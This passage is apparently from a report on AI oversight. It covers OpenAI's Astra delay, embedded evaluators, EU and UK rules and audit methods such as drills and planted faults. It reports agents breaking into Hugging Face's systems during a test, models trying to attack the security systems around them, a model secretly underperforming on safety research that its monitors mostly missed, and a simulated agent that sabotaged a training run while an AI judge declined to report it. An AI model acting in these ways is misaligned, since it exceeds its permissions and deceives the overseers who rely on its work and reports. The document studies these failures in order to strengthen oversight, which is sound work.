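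The Safety Advisory Group might not have helped, because OpenAI's framework concentrates on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement. That would give testers' doubts more weight, if the person who approves the launch is willing to refuse colleagues whose measurements look good.

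### The delay to Astra

The best evidence that a company's safety arrangements can constrain its models comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the break-in.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
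|---|---|
| After the break-in | Paused the use of frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
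| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

These decisions changed what the models could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and barriers between risky work and the internet. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the finished Astra model refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself.

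Neither account identifies who decided on the pause or the delay. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended them, or the board committee may have insisted. Executives may also have acted without any objection, because one of their models had just broken into another company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that frontier companies were facing more scrutiny after several models escaped their safeguards during testing. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what the group recommended and when.

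The framework's threshold more plausibly deserves some of the credit. OpenAI added the extra monitoring on the day it decided that Astra might be Critical, and its framework required safeguards during development for any model at that level. But OpenAI itself decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The release came only 27 days after the first announcement.

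No frontier company appears to have published a case from 2026 in which an objection from a named officer or a board delayed or changed a release. Such cases may have happened in private. A company has some reason to keep them quiet, since they would reveal that it nearly released something its own staff thought unsafe. But it would also gain from showing that its officers have real power, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that they don't.

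One of OpenAI's new rules lets more junior staff stop a model without first proving that something is wrong or finding a senior manager. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight Capital's staff had no such instruction on the morning its router failed.

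The rule still depends on people. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity. If both stages take the full half-hour, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions before anyone pauses it. The isolation and network barriers apply during that hour without anyone having to decide anything. For Astra's public version, OpenAI uses monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

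### The autumn resignations

Employees who think the internal arrangements have failed can leave and speak publicly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

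Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The pause in August supports the claim about slowing down, but it does not answer Robinson's criticism, because a company can react well to a public failure and still discourage staff from raising doubts beforehand.

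Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the public would learn more about the companies' failings, but the companies would lose the people most likely to object, such as the testers inside OpenAI who warned about GPT-4o. However, an employee who stays and is overruled does not constrain the company, and may make it look more careful than it is.

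The 2023 crisis suggests that resignations put real pressure on a company when nearly all its employees threaten to leave at once. A few departures mostly give outsiders information. The month Coxon left, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both promised to let in outside assessors. Public concern about the resignations may have contributed to these promises, but the Hugging Face break-in and US government pressure are also plausible reasons.

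### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors could independently review the evidence that executives and boards receive from their own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive people, wants assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

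In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

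| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Staff and duration | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Company veto over conclusions | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact confidential material | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
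| Right to describe the limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but regarded the programme as a retreat from the pledge. Safety researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo wants to find out whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. By December there was concern that it might have too little access to reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

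Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain limits on its access as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets Apollo tell readers when it found nothing because it was not allowed to look. Otherwise, a company could present an inconclusive assessment as a favourable one.

Wide access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, including Google and Meta, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart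 from exceptions it identifies.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to provide the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. In Bovens's terms, the committee could question the company but did not get enough information to judge its answer.

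### Whether an assessor's finding changes a decision

METR's conclusions matter for Anthropic's own rules. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agrees.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy is met when the rate of progress doubles, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and it seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a model's effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

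METR's finding resembles this threshold but does not show that Anthropic has crossed it. The threshold concerns progress across capabilities in general, not only on well-specified tasks, compared with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. Anthropic itself decides whether its models meet the test. If it decides they do, it must obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers those models and that it publishes with significant redactions, but it would not automatically have to stop training.

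In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. By the time METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A better safety argument doesn't change how a model already in use behaves, although writing one may reveal a danger that the company then has to address.

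Anthropic compares its embedded assessors with bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but the two are more alike in access than in power. Bank examiners report to an agency that can give a bank orders, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that assessors can delay a release. An assessor can affect a model only by persuading someone inside the company, or by publishing something that leads customers, politicians or employees to put pressure on the company.

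An outside assessor's influence depends on its independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's policy requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the external reviewers of its risk reports, which makes it harder for executives to choose a lenient reviewer. Assessors who hope to be invited back may still soften their criticism.

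### The six conditions

The frontier companies have better technical means of control than any other organisation discussed so far. They can pause training, restrict a model's access or restore an earlier version within about a day. Their leaders also have clear authority, although at Anthropic the position of an officer who disagrees with the chief executive is uncertain.

How much time reviewers have depends on when they examine a model. A company can take months before release, but a capable model can do harm while staff are still testing it, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. Isolation and other technical limits are therefore as important inside the company as they are for customers.

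Senior people get much of their information from staff whose success depends on the release, and increasingly from AI. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly underperformed on safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed it. Even a conscientious officer could make the wrong decision when approving a model on the basis of such research.

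The people involved understand the systems they oversee better than those in the other cases do, since many have built such models themselves. But OpenAI did not test for flattery until after it had released a flattering model, and a company could likewise release a model with a more dangerous trait that nobody has thought to measure.

Motive is the hardest condition to judge from outside. The EU code's separation of the monitoring executive from research and products would help. So would having that executive report directly to the board, an arrangement that was associated with better results at American banks in the financial crisis. Legal penalties are less likely to matter, because a delay that lets a competitor release first could cost a company far more than a fine. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company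 required to publish a framework.

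## How to test whether an arrangement constrains a system

A frontier AI company, a bank or a hospital can usually show that somebody is accountable for its AI. It is harder to show that the system would behave differently without that person. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several standards for judging human oversight, which differ in what counts as proof. Auditors, regulators and other outsiders can also run their own tests if an organisation gives them access.

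### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

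- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. The duty to suspend would directly change what a system does, while the other duties mostly give people information, understanding, authority and technical means. Neither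 article sets a minimum time for reviewing a decision.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with either article.

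The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. What counts as proof of compliance will therefore depend heavily on the standards.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer has been trained on automation bias and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it even if its overseers have never caught an error. The empirical test needs specialists,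 and its results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear.

### Meaningful human review

Data protection law addresses the narrower question of whether a person really took part in a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and a token review does not exempt a decision from this restriction. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

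The Dutch data protection regulator published guidance on human review of algorithmic decisions in July 2025. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's score and the data behind it would not meet that requirement.

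Since 5 February 2026, British rules have given organisations more freedom to make wholly automated decisions if they provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* advises employers that a human review counts only if the reviewer can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

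The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

A recruiter may have the authority to change an automated rejection but only a few seconds to review each applicant. To find out whether her review matters, a regulator would need to see which rejections she changed and whether she was right. An employer whose recruiters have no time to review could instead admit that the decisions are automated and give applicants a way to challenge them. That may protect applicants better than a reviewer who approves everything, as long as applicants know they can complain and someone has time to deal with the complaints.

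### Evidence before use

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power combines authority with technical means, knowledge combines information with understanding, and fitting intentions correspond to motive. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which the six conditions leave implicit. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition, even if the person is willing to stop the system and has a working way to do it.

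According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. By this standard, the person in a moral crumple zone is neither responsible for the failure nor effective at preventing it. An assessor still has to judge how much power or knowledge is enough to meet the conditions. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that could help or hinder an overseer, such as training and time pressure, but say that some of the links between these factors and the conditions need further research.

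In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard comes closest to testing whether an arrangement constrains a system, but it is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate how much harm would have happened without the oversight.

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and show empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Officials left Robodebt's income averaging out of the papers for Cabinet; under Green's proposal, they would have had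 to defend it in public. But tests before launch, like the laboratory experiments, may overstate how carefully people will check later.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that an organisation's accountability "has to be translated into the deployment before the action occurs". In its example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could get the job to finish by loosening the check that would have revealed a physical error. Although the laboratory might answer for the false result later, that would not stop the agent from changing the check, but a software rule requiring separate approval for such changes could.

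DeBardeleben wants proof that a control works when somebody tries it. Testers should introduce a risky change into the deployment and see whether the monitor catches it. They should also check that the agent stops when its permission is unclear, and that staff can undo a bad change under stress.

Testing the monitor matters even when it is another AI system. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. The AI judge that reviewed the record shared the agent's objection and declined to report the sabotage.

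### Tracing the owner's name to a setting

An auditor can spend an afternoon testing whether owners control their systems. She chooses ten systems at random from the organisation's register, asks each owner to make a change that matters, and checks whether the change takes effect. In the online shop, the customer-service manager might lower the refund ceiling from £200 to £150 on a test copy of the agent. The auditor then submits a valid claim for £180. If the agent pays it without a person's approval, the manager does not control the ceiling. If the manager has to ask a technical colleague to lower it, the auditor should record who that is and how long the change takes.

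An owner who passes the test has the authority and the technical means to change the system, and at least knows that she owns it. The test does not show whether she would notice when a change was needed.

An organisation could cheat by briefing its owners the day before the test or giving them temporary permissions. The auditor can check when each owner received the permission. She can draw part of the sample from payment records or system accounts, which would also reveal systems missing from the register. She should return a week later to check that no colleague has quietly restored the old setting. That would have much the same effect as the "pseudo-options" Sterz and colleagues warn about, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does.

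### Comparing response time with time to harm

An owner can prevent serious harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

Time to harm is the time before the damage exceeds what the organisation has decided in advance it can bear. Suppose the shop can bear £2,000 of bad refunds. Its agent issues 400 refunds a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and in the worst case pays the maximum each time.

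| Refund ceiling | Time to £2,000 if every refund is bad | Time to £2,000 if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 36 minutes | 6 hours |
| £50 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 24 hours |

If the manager looks at the refunds every morning and needs an hour to decide and act, a fault could last 25 hours, which is too long in all four cases. If she looks every four hours, it could last five hours. That is short enough when one refund in ten is bad, provided she spots the problem the first time she looks. Otherwise the shop needs an automatic alarm, a lower ceiling or a daily limit on the total.

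Some agents act much faster. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July 2026 break-in, which lasted several days. If it lasted five days, that is an average of one action about every 25 seconds. For irreversible actions, only a block or prior approval can pass this test.

Passing means that an owner could step in soon enough, though she may still miss the fault. An organisation can make its response times look shorter by measuring from when an alert arrives instead of when the fault began, or by averaging over weekdays when everyone is at work. An outsider should use past incidents, measure from the first bad action, and look at the slowest responses, including those at night.

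### Planting known faults

The seeded-fault test for code reviewers also suits other kinds of work. A tester might plant refunds without a valid claim, or errors in a supplier's readiness report. Directors could agree to be tested too, by occasionally receiving a board paper that leaves out a failed test. The tester must keep a list of the faults and remove any that get through before they do harm.

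Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, or 40%. With only 50 faults, luck could have moved that figure a long way. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that fit the result:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the share caught (0.4), *n* is the number of faults (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The calculation gives (0.438 ± 0.141)/1.077, or about 28% to 54%. A company that had counted on its reviewers to catch 60% of faults would have to change its plans, but it would not yet know whether they catch a third or a half. If the reviewers caught 80 of 200 faults, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

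Counting the faults that reviewers catch measures how well they check. To test whether a named owner improves their checking, the tester needs to compare similar reviewers with and without one. Suppose reviewers whose work has a named owner catch 20 of 50 faults, and those without one catch 15 of 50. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29, so the owner might have made no difference. If the true catch rates were 30% and 40%, the tester would need about 350 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

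A good score shows that reviewers can find faults like the planted ones. Managers could raise the score by planting obvious faults or by warning staff that a test is under way, so an outsider should choose the faults, base them on real incidents, and spread them over several weeks. Reviewers could also score well by rejecting nearly everything, so the tester has to count how much sound work they reject. Catching a fault constrains the system only if the rejected action does not go ahead, and the tester should confirm this in the system's own records.

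Reviewers' scores may fall over time. The World Economic Forum article argues that people lose the skill to oversee a task once AI does it for them, and recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot. An organisation could repeat the test every few months and have reviewers do one round unaided. If they can no longer find faults, their approval is weak evidence that the system's work is sound.

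### Stopping the system without warning

In an unannounced drill, a tester reports a convincing problem to whoever is on duty and measures how long the system takes to stop. The timing should continue until the last queued action has finished or been cancelled, because an agent may carry on with work it had already started. Some drills should be held at night or while the owner is on holiday, to check whether the deputy knows what to do and has the right permissions.

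Stopping an AI system can do harm if it leaves a payment half-finished or staff without a warning they rely on. A hospital should therefore run the drill on one ward, with a fallback ready, or on a copy of the system. The tester should also check that staff can keep working without the system and restart it safely.

A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%. For 300 trials,

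(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

If an arrangement passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After ten successful drills the exact limit is 26%, and after 300 it is about 1%. An organisation is unlikely to wake its owners for 300 drills, but a tester can easily send 300 forbidden payments to a test copy of a technical limit. This makes it practical to gather much stronger evidence about automatic blocks than about people. Even with a 1% failure rate, an agent that attempted 100 forbidden payments a day would get one through each day on average.

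The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same forbidden payment 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, so the tester should vary the payment's amount, its wording and how it reaches the system.

A successful drill shows that the people on duty that day could stop the system once they were told of a problem, but not that they would have found the problem themselves. Managers can make the drill easier to pass by warning staff, choosing a quiet day, or having staff stop a copy that lacks the live system's connections. An outsider can guard against the first two by choosing the time and telling only one or two people beforehand.

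### Following up refusals

Refusals can give the most direct evidence, because an auditor can see what a system was about to do and what it did instead. She asks for every occasion in the past year when the owner, reviewer or board refused an action, delayed it or demanded a change, and traces what happened next. The action may have been cancelled or improved, or someone else may have approved it a week later, in which case the refusal only delayed it.

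An auditor can also find out what happened to the person who refused. If she lost her bonus or her role soon afterwards, her colleagues will probably refuse less often. Sterz and colleagues point to a milder deterrent. Overseers who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding. The auditor can compare the work needed to approve with the work needed to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page form, the organisation is encouraging approval, whatever its stated policy.

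A refusal that nobody later reversed proves that a person changed what the system did at least once. The refusal may still have been a mistake, since people sometimes override correct outputs, so a count of refusals is weak evidence by itself. If there are no refusals, the proposals may have been good or nobody may have read them. Deliberately putting faults into some proposals can help to tell which. Managers who know that an auditor will count refusals can arrange a few trivial ones, so the auditor should concentrate on refusals that cost the organisation money or delayed its work.

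The same test works for the boards of AI companies, which make few but important decisions. An embedded assessor could ask for a list of the releases that the board or a safety officer questioned, with the date of each objection and what changed in the model before release. The company could redact technical details and still publish how many releases were delayed by objections.

### Comparing incident rates

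The last test measures harm directly. An organisation that plans to name owners for all its agents can do so in stages, choosing at random which teams go first. It can then compare the harm caused by agents in those teams with the harm caused by agents in teams still waiting.

Suppose a company names owners in half its teams in January and in the rest in July. In the six months before January, both halves had eight serious incidents per 100,000 actions. In the next six months, the rate falls to five in the teams with owners and to six in the teams without. Because the rate falls by two even without owners, perhaps because the model improved, the best estimate of the owners' effect is a fall of one. Comparing only the teams with owners before and after January would overstate the effect as a fall of three.

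However, if each half performs a million actions in six months, the rates correspond to 50 and 60 incidents, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. The company would need to record more actions or wait longer to be confident. For rare disasters, this test may never be conclusive, so an organisation has to rely on planted faults and drills.

A clear and lasting difference would be the best evidence that the arrangement reduces harm, but it would not show how. Owners might have set better limits or used their agents less. To distinguish these, the company should count incidents per action and report how much useful work the agents did.

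Incident figures are easy to manipulate, and an owner who answers for incidents has a reason to classify them as minor or not record them. Naming an owner can also raise the figures, because staff now know whom to tell about incidents. Measures the owner does not control, such as payments the bank reversed or complaints an independent body upheld, are more reliable.

### The nine cases compared

The table rates how far the accountable person in each case met the six conditions. For Knight's chief executive, TSB's chief information officer and the officials behind Robodebt, the ratings cover the months or years in which they could have prevented the failure. Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often accountable people prevent failures.

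| Case and accountable person | Information | Understanding | Authority | Technical means | Time | Motive | What actually changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: test-car operator | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if attentive | Weak | Uber's engineers changed the software and kept Volvo's brakes on, after the death and under pressure from several authorities |
| Experiments: people checking automated work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Varied | Varied | Nothing changed the aids, though some accountable participants checked them more carefully |
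| Amazon: senior engineer | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Scarce | Partly | Amazon reportedly added approvals and automated checks, with unknown effect on outages |
| AI agents: Microsoft's sponsors | Partly | Partly | To stop, not to correct | To stop, not to correct | Varied | Weak unless someone questions them | Access that expires stops an agent if the sponsor does nothing |
| Hospitals: clinical safety officer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Scarce | Weak | Epic's new sepsis model was more accurate, but no change is traceable to an officer |
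| Knight: chief executive | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing in time; regulators later made Knight hire a consultant and act on the findings |
| Banks: TSB's chief information officer | Partly | Partly | Yes | Until the move | Yes | Yes | He helped to postpone the move once, but nobody stopped it in April |
| Robodebt: ministers and department heads | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's opinion ended averaging |
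| Frontier AI companies: officers and boards | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Varied | Unclear | OpenAI withdrew a flattering model, and after a break-in it paused work and added isolation and monitoring |
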